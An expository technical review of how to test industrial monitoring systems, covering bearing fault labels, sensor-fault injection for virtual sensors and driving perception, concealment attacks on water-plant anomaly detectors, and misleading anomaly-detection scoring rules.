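Artificial defects are easy to label because the tester knows their location and size, and that they were there from the start. But when a bearing wears out on a rig, nobody sees the first crack. Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches*, tried counting a bearing as failed once its vibration exceeded a fixed level. That worked reasonably well for one set of worn-out bearings but not for another. They then used a program to group the recordings by frequency spectrum, and labelled the groups that occurred late in a bearing's life as failures.

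One of their models detected failures with an F1 score of 93%, using those labels and separate bearings for training and testing. But the labels and the model's input came from the same vibration signal, so the score partly measures how well the model reproduces the grouping. It doesn't measure whether the model can detect damage before the vibration changes enough to affect the grouping. A tester could get an independent label by stopping some bearings early and opening them.

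Artificial defects are still useful as a basic check. A monitor that misses a clean pit at a known position has a serious problem, and the tester can compare its output with the frequency from the formula. Passing this check is much weaker evidence of how the monitor will perform on natural damage, which can be spread along a ring or affect both rings at once. When Lessmeier and colleagues expanded their test on real damage to include three bearings with both rings damaged, majority-vote accuracy fell from 98.3% to 91.3%.

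Life tests also miss some types of damage. The international standard for bearing damage lists six main types, but the Paderborn dataset covers only fatigue and plastic deformation. A model can therefore pass on every Paderborn bearing without being tested on corrosion or damage from an electric current.

Keeping the same bearing out of both training and test data takes some care in a plant, because data systems often record which sensor a signal came from but not which bearing was installed at the time. Vieira and colleagues suggest testing on sensors that supplied no training data. A sensor can also pick up vibrations from neighbouring bearings, so they recommend keeping nearby sensors on the same side of the split. Maintenance staff could make such a test more informative by recording every replacement and inspecting the old bearing, which would give the tester a confirmed label for the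 signals from its last days in service.

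## Virtual sensors: injecting faults into recorded data

In the bearing tests, the machine was damaged and the sensor worked. But sensors also fail, and a model that depends on them can then give a wrong answer about a healthy machine. *Virtual sensors* are particularly vulnerable. These are models that estimate a quantity from other sensors' readings because measuring it directly would be too expensive or technically impossible. To test one, engineers take recordings for which they know the correct value, inject a fault into one of the inputs and measure how much the estimate changes.

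### The charge left in a battery

A driverless factory truck needs an estimate of the charge left in its battery, which no sensor measures directly. The simplest method adds up the current that has flowed out:

$$S(t) = S(0) - \frac{1}{Q}\int_0^t I(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $S$ is the share of charge left, $Q$ is the battery's capacity and $I$ is the measured current. Suppose a full battery holds 200 ampere-hours and the truck draws 20 amperes, so it runs for ten hours. If the current sensor reads 2 amperes too low, the formula subtracts only 180 ampere-hours over that time and still shows 10% charge when the battery is empty and the truck stops.

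A learned virtual sensor usually combines current with voltage and temperature, so it may partly compensate for a wrong current reading. Or it may have learned to rely almost entirely on one input. Accuracy on clean recordings doesn't show which is the case.

### How readings go wrong

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on sensors in smart homes, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but make its data wrong. The table applies the usual faults to six temperature readings $x(t)$, taken once a minute from a cooling circuit. Each fault starts at $t_0 = 2$, the third reading, except the spike, which affects only the fourth.

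| Fault | Recorded value | Readings, $t$ = 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x(t)$ | 50, 52, 54, 53, 51, 50 |
| Bias | $x(t) + b$, with $b = 5$ | 50, 52, 59, 58, 56, 55 |
| Gain | $a\,x(t)$, with $a = 1.1$ | 50, 52, 59.4, 58.3, 56.1, 55 |
| Drift | $x(t) + r\,(t - t_0)$, with $r = 2$ | 50, 52, 54, 55, 55, 56 |
| Frozen value | $x(t_0)$ | 50, 52, 54, 54, 54, 54 |
| Spike | $x(t) + A$ at $t = 3$ only, with $A = 20$ | 50, 52, 54, 73, 51, 50 |
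| Noise | $x(t) + \varepsilon(t)$, with random $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation 3 | 50, 52, 57, 49, 52, 48 |
| Dropout | 0 or no value | 50, 52, –, –, –, – |

An alarm for readings outside 40 to 60 degrees would catch only the spike and the dropout. The drift is especially misleading because the recorded temperature rises to 56 while the real one falls to 50. Bias and gain are almost indistinguishable here because the temperature varies so little. An attacker who can change readings could imitate any of these patterns, but the formulas describe accidental faults.

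### How often sensors fail in the field

In *Sensor Faults* (2010), Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan looked for spikes, noise and constant readings in four networks of small wireless sensors. The largest recording came from 64 weather stations that measured temperature every 30 seconds for six months. Spikes affected about 0.01% of the readings, or roughly 50 per station, and there were no noise or constant faults. In another network, which ran for three months, faults affected close to 20% of the readings.

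These percentages depend mostly on how long a fault lasts. A spike spoils one reading, while a sensor frozen for a week at the same sampling rate spoils about 20,000. In the oil-well recordings, nearly a fifth of the signals are frozen for an entire event, so counting bad readings would also make the data look much worse than counting failures would.

The figures also leave out bias and drift. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high still shows warm days and cool nights, so its readings look normal, and Sharma and colleagues had no reference measurements that would expose the error. They call detecting such calibration errors an open problem. The faults that are easiest to count may therefore not be the most common. The rates come from research networks of the 2000s and should not be applied to a modern plant. They still show that one deployment can have thousands of times more faulty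 readings than another.

### Ten faults in nine datasets

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, measured how such faults affect learned virtual sensors. Their benchmark has nine datasets from six fields. The table's last column gives the average error with a faulty input as a multiple of the error on clean data, for the least and most affected of nine models.

| Field | Estimated quantity | Inputs | Error with faults, as a multiple of clean error |
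|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality in Beijing (2 datasets) | Fine dust, two particle sizes | 9 | 1.04 to 1.16 |
| Battery | State of charge | 7 | 2.16 to 9.20 |
| Wrist-worn sensors | Heart rate | 6 | 1.10 to 2.19 |
| Chemical plant (simulated) | Concentration of one chemical | 33 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| Motor racing (3 datasets) | Sideways speed of the car | 22 | 1.11 to 1.95 |
| Road vehicle | Tyre temperature | 11 | 1.16 to 4.84 |

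The ten faults are bias, noise, spikes, a frozen value, two kinds of gain error, two kinds of drift and two kinds of clipping, in which the sensor flattens high and low values. Each fault has 20 severity levels, from 0.05 to 1. At severity 1, a bias shifts the signal by three times its standard deviation. The group altered one input at a time, which gives 1,400 combinations of input, fault and severity for the battery and 6,600 for the chemical plant.

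For each combination of fault $d$, input $c$ and severity $s$, they calculated the root-mean-square error $E_{d,c,s}$ of the estimates. The relative loss is the average over all $N$ combinations divided by the error on clean data:

$$R = \frac{1}{E_{\text{clean}}} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d,c,s} E_{d,c,s}$$

A model with $R = 2$ makes errors twice as large, on average, when one of its inputs is faulty.

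Two of the models, XGBoost and CatBoost, add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Four are neural networks. ModernTCN detects short patterns in the signals, and xLSTM-Mixer processes the readings in sequence. TST is a transformer, which weighs every time step against every other, and PatchTSMixer combines short segments of the signals. The remaining three are versions of TST with extra training against faults. One learns to repair corrupted inputs, another trains with some inputs missing, and the third trains on inputs with small changes chosen to worsen its predictions the most.

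### Whether the most accurate model stays ahead

The next table averages the results over all nine datasets. In the two middle columns, a model that was the best on every dataset would score 1. The two columns have different reference points, so a model's scores show how it compares with the other models, not its own loss.

| Model | Error on clean data | Error with faults | Increase in its own error |
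|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 1.40 | 111% |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.21 | 53% |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.16 | 39% |
| TST | 1.33 | 1.48 | 72% |
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.20 | 28% |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.71 | 40% |
| TST, trained to repair inputs | 1.60 | 1.32 | 27% |
| TST, trained with missing inputs | 1.69 | 1.62 | 48% |
| TST, trained on worst-case changes | 1.76 | 1.43 | 25% |

Injecting faults changed the ranking of the models. ModernTCN was the most accurate model on six of the nine clean datasets, but with faults its error more than doubled and it fell behind both tree methods and xLSTM-Mixer. For tyre temperature, it went from the best model to the worst, as its average error rose from 2.4 to 11.4 degrees.

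However, a model with a large relative loss can still be the right choice. ModernTCN's error in heart rate also more than doubled, from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, but the next best model had an error of 9.7 with faults. PatchTSMixer had a relative loss of only 40%, but it was the least accurate of all nine models both with and without faults. A buyer should therefore compare the models' errors with faults and use the relative loss only to understand those errors.

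The new order is also less certain than it appears in the table. When the methods are ranked by their error with faults present, the difference in average rank between ModernTCN and the tree methods is not statistically significant. There are only nine datasets, three of which come from one motor-racing collection and two from the same air-quality data.

An average over many inputs can hide one critical input. XGBoost's error for the chemical plant rose by only 0.7%, but this is weak evidence of robustness. On clean data, the model was only about a quarter better than a trivial predictor that always gives the average concentration, so it had little accuracy to lose, and the 0.7% is an average over 33 inputs, most of which may hardly affect the estimate. For at least one of them, a fault of severity 0.25 was enough to make XGBoost no better than the trivial predictor. Every model in the benchmark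 did that badly on at least one dataset.

Frozen values raised the error most, by 92% across all models, followed by bias at 81%. Noise and steady drift each added about 55%, spikes 19% and the milder form of clipping 7%. The drift figure probably understates the danger. Each model receives a short window of 20 to 512 readings, and the injected drift runs its full course within that window. A sensor that drifts over months would be off by a nearly constant amount in any one window, which would count as bias in the benchmark.

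The three versions of TST given extra training lost less accuracy under faults than the original, but they were less accurate on clean data. On faulty data, the version trained to repair its inputs was clearly more accurate than the original, while the version trained with missing inputs was less accurate. However, if a separate detector identifies the failed sensor and the system replaces its readings with their usual average, the error of the version trained with missing inputs rises by only 3.4%. Such a detector would have little trouble finding a dropout but could easily miss a bias.

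### From a faulty sensor to a collision

A larger error is dangerous only if it changes what a machine does. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, followed faults through to the movement of a vehicle. Their program, FADE, tests Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that combines camera images with distances from lidar, a laser scanner. The group modelled 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults, some from damage, such as a cracked lens, and others from the surroundings, such as rain or glare. For each fault they generated 100 traffic scenarios in a simulator. The test of one fault in one scenario goes like this:

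1. Apollo drives the scenario without a fault. The test continues only if it drives safely, so FADE doesn't blame the fault for a violation that would have happened anyway.
2. FADE injects four random variants of the fault, for example four patterns of raindrops, and repeats the scenario with each.
3. It scores each variant by how much it shortens the estimated time to a collision and how far the car departs from its fault-free path.
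4. A genetic algorithm, an optimiser modelled on breeding, combines and alters the highest-scoring variants. It stops when the best four have stayed the same for three generations.

The fault counts as dangerous in that scenario if more than five variants cause a violation. The group ran the whole experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of violations for similar disturbances of the two sensors. This average can be read as the number of scenarios out of 100.

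| Disturbance | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

The worst camera fault, a broken lens, caused 34.2 violations, and seven of the 16 camera faults caused fewer than three. Even the mildest lidar fault, noise from a defective circuit, caused 51. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo takes its distances from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to identify objects. Lidar data can therefore correct for a tilted camera, but a tilted lidar puts every obstacle in the wrong place, and the camera doesn't give Apollo the distances it would need to correct the error.

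Violations include collisions, obstructing other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. A car that noticed the fault and pulled over safely would also count as a violation, although stopping is often the right response. The group leaves severity to future work, so the counts don't show how many violations would have injured someone.

The 95 for a tilted lidar counts the scenarios in which the search found enough harmful tilts within the permitted range, so it isn't an accident rate either. A wider range includes more severe tilts. The group argues that the search adapts to any range but acknowledges that the range may affect the results.

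They also checked five kinds of fault on a real vehicle that ran Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or shifted the lidar, and shone a strong lamp at both sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users. On average, 60% (covered lens) to 92% (strong light) of the selected violations occurred again, which is good evidence that many of the simulated failures are real. The test could not show whether the simulated car passes scenarios that a real one would fail, because the group repeated only scenarios in which the simulated car had failed.

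### Choosing the size of a fault

How well a detector does in a fault-injection test depends heavily on the size of the faults, so a tester can get a good result simply by choosing bigger ones. When Sharma and colleagues injected long stretches of noise to test fault detectors, three of their methods found all of it once the noise was strong enough. With the weakest noise, two of those three found only 23% and 71% of the faulty readings.

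Brandt and colleagues set the maximum fault size at three standard deviations of each signal, a common threshold for treating a value as abnormal. This puts all their datasets on one scale, but it makes the fault size depend on how much the process varies instead of how the sensor fails. With the same thermometer, the largest bias would be 30 degrees in a process where the temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, but only 1.5 degrees in a well-controlled process with a standard deviation of half a degree. The group has not yet tested whether a different limit would change the ranking.

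Testers can also set the fault size separately for each signal. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (2019) used spikes of 50 to 200% of the reading for the temperature inside a sensor box but 10 to 50% for soil moisture. Spikes made up 1.5% of the altered data, about 150 times their share at the weather stations, and this higher frequency shortens the test.

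A sensor's data sheet gives a sensible lower limit on fault size, since an error within the stated accuracy is not a fault. Attarha and Förster, in *Sensing the Unknowns* (2024), used this rule to label readings from cheap air sensors that they had heated or let age or get dirty. They then trained classifiers on artificial faults and tested them on the real ones. The table gives the accuracy of one type, a support vector classifier.

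| Faults in the training data | Degraded humidity sensor | Dirty humidity sensor | Degraded CO₂ sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 61.3% | 44.1% | 50.1% |
| Drift | 61.3% | 44.1% | 62.8% |
| Bias | 70.5% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Gain | 79.3% | 77.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise, bias and gain together | 84.4% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| Real faults | 85.3% | 84.8% | 88.9% |

The classifier trained on noise alone missed every real fault, since its accuracy, precision and F1 score are consistent only if it called every reading normal. Training on a mixture of three faults worked almost as well as training on real ones. Part of this result may come from tuning, because Attarha and Förster report the fault sizes that worked best on the real test data, and a mixture has more sizes to adjust. With a neural network, no training set was consistently best. For the degraded humidity sensor, the network reached 86.4% after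 training on noise and gain, but only 75.3% with all three faults and 62.3% with real ones. Still, adding a single fault term to a healthy sensor's data evidently does not reproduce the behavior of a worn sensor.

### One cause, several faults

Dirt can bias a humidity sensor's readings, make them drift and finally leave them stuck at one value. A single cause can also disable several sensors at once. In the network at Intel's Berkeley laboratory, one of four that Sharma and colleagues examined, 54 small devices measured temperature, humidity and light. The temperature readings became noisy or constant mainly in the last few days, when the batteries could no longer supply enough voltage. Sharma and colleagues report no correlation among faults in space or time, but that is hard to reconcile with batteries running down in the same week.

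A shared cause can make simultaneous faults much more common. If two sensors are each faulty 0.1% of the time and their faults are independent, both are faulty together 0.0001% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's faulty time comes from a shared power supply, both are faulty together at least 0.01% of the time, which is at least a hundred times as often. A virtual sensor that copes well with any single fault may then have no healthy input left.

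The benchmark by Brandt and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it alters one input at a time, though the group plans to add faults in several sensors. The benchmark's battery dataset has seven inputs derived from current, voltage and temperature, so even one failed sensor might corrupt more than one input.

Tian and colleagues injected some faults together, but only where one condition would cause both. Strong light, which blinds the camera and the lidar at once, increased the number of violations considerably. The results for rain are harder to explain, because rain on both sensors led to 38.7 violations, fewer than the 85.8 for rain and snow on the lidar alone. The lidar fault also includes snow, mist and mud, which may block more of the view than rain does, but Tian and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

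Testers can build such cases from the machine's wiring plan and layout. For each power supply, cable, bracket and protective window, they list the sensors that depend on it and alter all those sensors' signals from the same moment in a recording. In the truck, a failed supply might set current, voltage and temperature to zero together. The correct output would be a fault message, not an estimate of the charge.

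## Water plants: anomaly detectors tested with falsified readings

A saboteur at a water plant may falsify sensor readings so that nobody notices an overflowing tank. Because such errors are planned, unlike accidental sensor faults, researchers have tested the detectors that monitor these plants against an attacker who chooses the false values. This is adversarial testing in the sense used in security research.

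In a typical plant, small industrial computers called controllers read nearby sensors and switch pumps and valves. They also send the readings to a central computer, where operators monitor the plant and an anomaly detector checks for signs of an attack. Many industrial networks do not verify who sent a message, so false readings can reach the detector. The concealment studies assume damage to the process and test only whether false readings can hide the damage.

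### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Most of these detectors learn from normal operation alone, as some of the oil-well detectors did. A *reconstruction-based detector* learns how the readings usually fit together and uses this to rebuild each new set. It often contains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The network rebuilds familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. Other detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones. For $n$ sensors with readings $r_i$ and rebuilt or predicted values $v_i$, the error is

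$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)^2$$

The detector raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

Suppose a detector monitors the level, inflow and outflow of a tank, each measured as a share of its sensor's range. In normal operation, the inflow is high only when the tank is nearly empty. The table uses invented values and a threshold of 0.01.

| Situation | Level, inflow, outflow | Rebuilt values | Error | Alarm |
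|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.41, 0.38 | 0.0003 | No |
| Tank about to overflow | 0.95, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.38 | 0.0505 | Yes |
| The same, with a false level of 0.50 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.37 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| The same, with a false level of 0.20 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.67, 0.32 | 0.0007 | No |

A level of 0.50 is normal on its own, but it does not fit the high inflow. An attacker therefore has to match the relations between the sensors as well as each sensor's normal range.

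Averaging over many sensors makes a single wrong value harder to detect. With three sensors and this threshold, one wrong reading triggers the alarm on its own if it is off by at least 0.17 of its range. With 82 sensors, it would have to be off by at least 0.91.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked a detector whose threshold lies above 99.5% of the reconstruction errors in the training data. At one reading per second, the remaining 0.5% would put 432 readings over the threshold on a normal day. The detector therefore averages the error over a period, which the group set to 60 seconds for one dataset and 45 minutes for another. A longer period reduces false alarms but can delay real ones or cause the detector to miss a short attack.

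### Two testbeds and a simulated town

Most of these studies use three datasets: SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) still lists all three as widely used. SWaT and WADI come from physical testbeds at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. BATADAL comes from a simulator and is named after a competition, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms.

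| Dataset | System | Normal operation | Attacks | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Room-sized plant that treats water in six stages | 7 days | 36 in 4 days | 51 |
| WADI | Scaled-down distribution network with tanks and consumers | 14 days | 15 in 2 days | 126 |
| BATADAL | Simulated network with seven tanks | 365 days | 14 | 43 |

In one SWaT attack, the reported level of a tank stayed fixed while a pump emptied it for 20 minutes. The number of attacks in SWaT depends on how they are counted, so two papers that report the share of attacks detected may be using different lists. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) counts 41, of which 28 affect a single signal.

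Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, noticed an artefact in BATADAL's attack 12, which makes a tank overflow by reporting too low a level. The simulated network returns to its usual cycle as soon as the attack ends, although a real one would need time to use up the extra water. The recording also shows the true status of a valve, although the attacker had hidden it, according to the competition's report. A detector could therefore find this attack from valve data that should have been concealed, and it never has to handle a gradual return to normal.

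In SWaT, the plant can take a long time to settle after an attack. This period is labelled normal, so an alarm during it counts as false. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* that developers who tune a detector on such data will set its thresholds too high, making it easier to attack than a well-tuned detector. For their own tests, the researchers set the thresholds on stretches of normal data that began at least ten minutes after an attack.

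The real recordings also drift. Zizzo and colleagues found that readings from one SWaT water conductivity sensor soon left the range of the training data, even with all attacks removed. Kravchik and Shabtai found large differences between the training and test data for many SWaT signals, but for only one of BATADAL's 43. Both groups left out the drifting signals. Zizzo and colleagues kept only flows, levels, pumps and valves, so their results do not cover the chemical sensors, which matter most to the people who drink the water. Kravchik and Shabtai used the test data to decide which signals to drop, which an operator cannot do in advance.

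### How much an attacker has to control

Erba and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and falsify messages on their way to the central computer. They compare an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold exactly with one who knows only the general type of detector and has recordings of normal operation. Those recordings are enough to produce plausible false readings.

The tests limit which sensors the attacker can change. The pumping stations of a water network can be kilometres apart, and someone who breaks into one controls only the sensors connected there. A test that lets the attacker change every sensor would exaggerate the danger and could not show which connections need protection first. The attacker also has to produce each false value before the next reading is due.

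The table shows the detector's recall, here the share of attacked time steps that it flagged.

| Attacker | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No falsified readings | 60% | 68% |
| Changes all sensors, replays old readings | 0% | 7% |
| Changes all sensors, knows the detector | 14% | 7% |
| Changes all sensors, does not know the detector | 14% | 31% |
| Changes one controller's sensors, replays old readings | 36% | 64% |
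| Changes one controller's sensors, knows the detector | 34% | 12% |
| Changes one controller's sensors, does not know the detector | 34% | 36% |
| The same, and can read only those sensors | 39% | 45% |

In the group's tests, falsifying four of WADI's 82 monitored sensors lowered recall from 68% to 12%. Keeping the detector's details secret helped the defender on WADI but made no difference on BATADAL. Limiting the attacker's recordings to 5% of the normal data helped little, with recall at 22% on BATADAL and 24% on WADI.

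Replaying old readings hides an attack well when the attacker controls every sensor, because the detector then receives the readings of a normal day. If the attacker controls only some sensors, the replayed values can be inconsistent with current readings from the others. In one series of BATADAL tests, Erba and colleagues chose the sensors most favorable to the attacker. Replaying only some of them raised the detector's average recall, which fell once the attacker replayed 40 of the 43 signals. They conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the signals, but their other results do not support such a general rule. Replaying the sensors of a single BATADAL controller lowered recall from 60% to 36%, and on WADI, replaying three or more signals was enough to lower it. The WADI result may be partly due to looser relations between signals, since consumer demand there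 changes irregularly and some sensors are noisy or faulty.

Recall here is the share of attack moments that the detector flags, so a detector with 14% recall could still warn operators about every attack if the flagged moments are spread over all of them. The group's live test on the WADI testbed is more informative on this point because they counted whole attacks. They manipulated the process five times, for 1 to 22 minutes each. The detector detected four of the five manipulations without concealment and none with it. It had also raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes, in seven hours of normal operation.

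This is good evidence that an attacker can compute the false values fast enough on a running plant. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, because the group simulated the change to the readings instead of intercepting messages, and let it affect every sensor. The group hid all four detectable attacks, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as 47%.

### The fewest sensors that hide an attack

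Zizzo and colleagues looked for the smallest set of sensors an attacker would have to falsify to hide each SWaT attack from start to finish, without raising a single alarm. The detector predicts each reading from earlier ones. The attacker knows the detector and how the plant will behave during the attack, but not the random noise in the sensors.

Counting two pairs of back-to-back attacks as single attacks left 34. When the detector monitored 12 flow and level sensors, it found 24 attacks, and the attacker could hide 23 of these by falsifying an average of 2.87 sensors. When it also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 signals, it found 29 attacks. The attacker could hide 27 of these but had to falsify an average of 3.74 signals. Sensor noise caused all three failures to hide an attack. With 26 signals, replaying recorded readings required falsifying an average of 10.26 signals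 and failed to hide six attacks.

Attacks that had disturbed many signals were harder to hide. In the smaller system, the attacker had to falsify readings from an average of 5.63 sensors if at least six had triggered an alarm, but only 1.4 if fewer had. An operator could use such results to decide which sensor connections to secure first.

The group then trained a second detector in the same way and tested it on the same false readings. It missed 18 of the 23 hidden attacks in the smaller system and 15 of the 27 in the larger one. An attacker's uncertainty about the exact detector therefore gives a plant some protection, but the plant should not rely on it. All these tests used recordings, so they do not show whether an attacker could predict a running plant's behavior well enough to hide an attack.

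### A different attacker, the opposite result

Kravchik and Shabtai reached a much more reassuring conclusion with the same SWaT data. Their attacker also knows everything about the detector, but can falsify readings only at the sensor, so the controller receives the same false value as the detector. Each false reading must therefore make the controller cause the damage while still looking normal to the detector.

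Researchers examined 18 attacks that rely on false sensor readings. One attack drains a tank by reporting too high a level, and they could hide it from a detector that monitored only the level sensor. When the detector also monitored a second signal, the false readings that still passed as normal no longer caused the damage. Other attacks were at least as hard to hide.

Kravchik and Shabtai consider their attacker more realistic because many plants keep controllers and networks in a protected area but leave sensors in the open. That may be true of some plants, but it does not make the detector robust in general. Erba and colleagues show the effect of separately falsifying the messages to the central computer. Kravchik and Shabtai's search may also have missed false readings that would have worked. They could not test their readings on a real plant, and they say that other attacks might be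 easier to hide.

### Detectors that accept a frozen plant

In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) used a simpler test that needs no optimiser. They tested four published detectors that learn from data without a physical model of the plant. During each attack, they replaced the readings with earlier ones, with each sensor's average value, or with random values around that average. A person would easily see that constant readings are wrong, because water levels and flows do not all stop changing at once. The table gives the recall when the attacker could change every signal that the detector uses.

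| How the detector works | Data | Original readings | Replay | Constant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the recent course of one signal with its usual pattern | SWaT | 63% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Checks rules found in the data of all sensors | BATADAL | 47% | 1.3% | 0.05% | 49% |
| Predicts one signal from its own past | BATADAL | 28% | 0.5% | 0% | 31% |
| Classifies three signals at two points in time | Simulated SWaT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

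The second detector fails because its rules apply only when something happens, such as a pump starting. If every reading stays constant, nothing appears to happen, so the detector has no rule to check. Falsifying only four of the 43 signals reduced its recall to 1.4%.

The fourth detector was the only one that resisted every kind of false reading except replay. To find out why, Erba and Tippenhauer removed parts of its input. Constant readings defeated it when the second point in time was removed, and all three kinds of false reading defeated it when it had only one signal. Its strength therefore comes from comparing several signals over time. However, it monitored only three simulated signals, and the result may not carry over to a plant with dozens.

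The other results also call for some caution, because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the second and third detectors from their descriptions and could not reproduce the second one's published results on SWaT and WADI. They read the first detector's threshold off a graph. The exact figures may understate the original detectors' performance, but a poorly chosen setting would not easily explain a drop from 47% to almost zero.

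### A scoring rule that rewards random alarms

Operators need a timely warning but don't need the detector to flag every second of an attack, so many papers have used a scoring rule called *point adjustment*. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the rule raises the F1 score from 32% to 85% for the same predictions.

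The effect is even larger for long attacks. According to *SRLR* (2025), the SWaT test data contain 449,919 points, about 12.14% of which belong to attacks. Suppose a detector ignores the plant and flags 1% of points at random. Its F1 score is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of correctly flagged points, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed attack points.

| Scoring | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
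|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second counts | 546 | 3,953 | 54,074 | 12% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Point adjustment | 54,620 | 3,953 | 0 | 93% | 100% | 96.5% |

The second row assumes that all 36 attacks have the same length, about 25 minutes. The chance that the device misses every second of such an attack is less than one in a million. In the real data it would miss some short attacks, but these contain few of the attack seconds. The device would raise about 36 alarms an hour, yet it scores higher than the 85.6% that the trained detector of Zizzo and colleagues reached under the ordinary rule.

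*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) explains the effect through the formula for precision. If $p$ is the share of attacked time and $q$ is the rate of random alarms, the adjusted precision is

$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

provided that at least one alarm falls into every attack. Fewer random alarms then mean a higher score, and the longer the attacks are, the fewer alarms it takes to hit them all.

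*Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that Kim and colleagues tested random scores on published benchmarks in 2022. The random scores beat the leading methods on most datasets under point adjustment but came last when each point was scored separately. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) repeated the test on artificial labels and got an F1 score of 89.1% from random numbers.

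*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes stricter rules. One counts an attack as detected only if the detector flags a minimum share of it, and another only if the first alarm comes soon enough. If one alarm per attack is enough, the paper recommends a score that combines the share of attacks found with the ordinary precision. The random device would score about 22%, because 88% of its alarms are false. The time limit seems the most useful addition for an overflowing tank, since an alarm in the last second of an attack comes too late. The BATADAL competition already based half its score on the time to detection.

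A stricter rule does not help much if developers run a method many times and publish only the best run. Lyu tested this on 250 recordings from other fields, using *affiliation F1*, a newer score that gives partial credit for alarms close to an anomaly. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector on 11% of the recordings. With the best of 41 random attempts, the share rose to 98%. For scores based on precision and recall, the share was at most 14%. Lyu recommends that developers publish a single run or say how many they tried.

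The concealment studies did not use point adjustment. Erba and colleagues counted individual time steps, and Zizzo and colleagues required that the detector raise no alarms at all. Measuring concealment with point adjustment could understate its effect, because a single alarm would count a long attack as fully detected even if the detector missed nearly all of it.

### What the attacks say about accidental faults

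Results from the optimised attacks give little indication of how often a detector would miss an accidental fault. A failing sensor does not adjust its errors to fit the other readings, so it usually breaks the relations the detector has learned. The 12% recall on WADI was measured with four false signals that fit the rest of the plant's readings, a combination that accidental faults would hardly ever produce.

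Constant readings can come from a frozen sensor as well as from an attacker. Erba and Tippenhauer used each sensor's average, while a frozen sensor keeps its last value, but if a sensor freezes and the process then goes wrong, the detector receives much the same input as in their test. A plant can test this case with ordinary fault injection, by freezing one signal in a recording of a known disturbance and checking whether the detector still raises an alarm.

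A detector that catches accidental faults may still miss deliberate attacks. The dataset *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) combines real water measurements with a simulated network and adds both attacks and faults. When tested on types of attack or fault missing from their training data, the best detectors recognised drift and crude false readings better than chance, but did no better than chance on replayed readings and carefully hidden false ones.

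### Newer defences and better test data

One common defence is to train a model on adversarial examples. Erba and colleagues argued that this does not suit detectors that learn only from normal operation and so never train on attacks. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) instead uses detectors that also learn from labelled attacks, and adds altered versions of the SWaT attacks to their training data. Kravchik and Shabtai noted that such detectors may recognise only the kinds of attack they have seen. A fair test would therefore keep whole types of attack out of the training data.

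*SRLR* recovers the controller's logic by searching for formulas that fit the data. A monitor can then check whether the controller still follows that logic. This could expose a manipulated controller, but false readings that agree with the logic might still pass. Authenticated sensor signals would address the cause more directly. Erba and colleagues expect them to prevent such attacks in the end, but with drawbacks for normal operation.

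An attacker may also tamper with a detector's training data before the detector is in use. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested eleven detectors on SWaT with three families of such attacks at four levels of contamination. Detectors that performed well with clean training data were not necessarily robust. The benchmark of virtual sensors showed a similar result for faulty inputs, so buyers of either detectors or virtual sensors need to test robustness separately.

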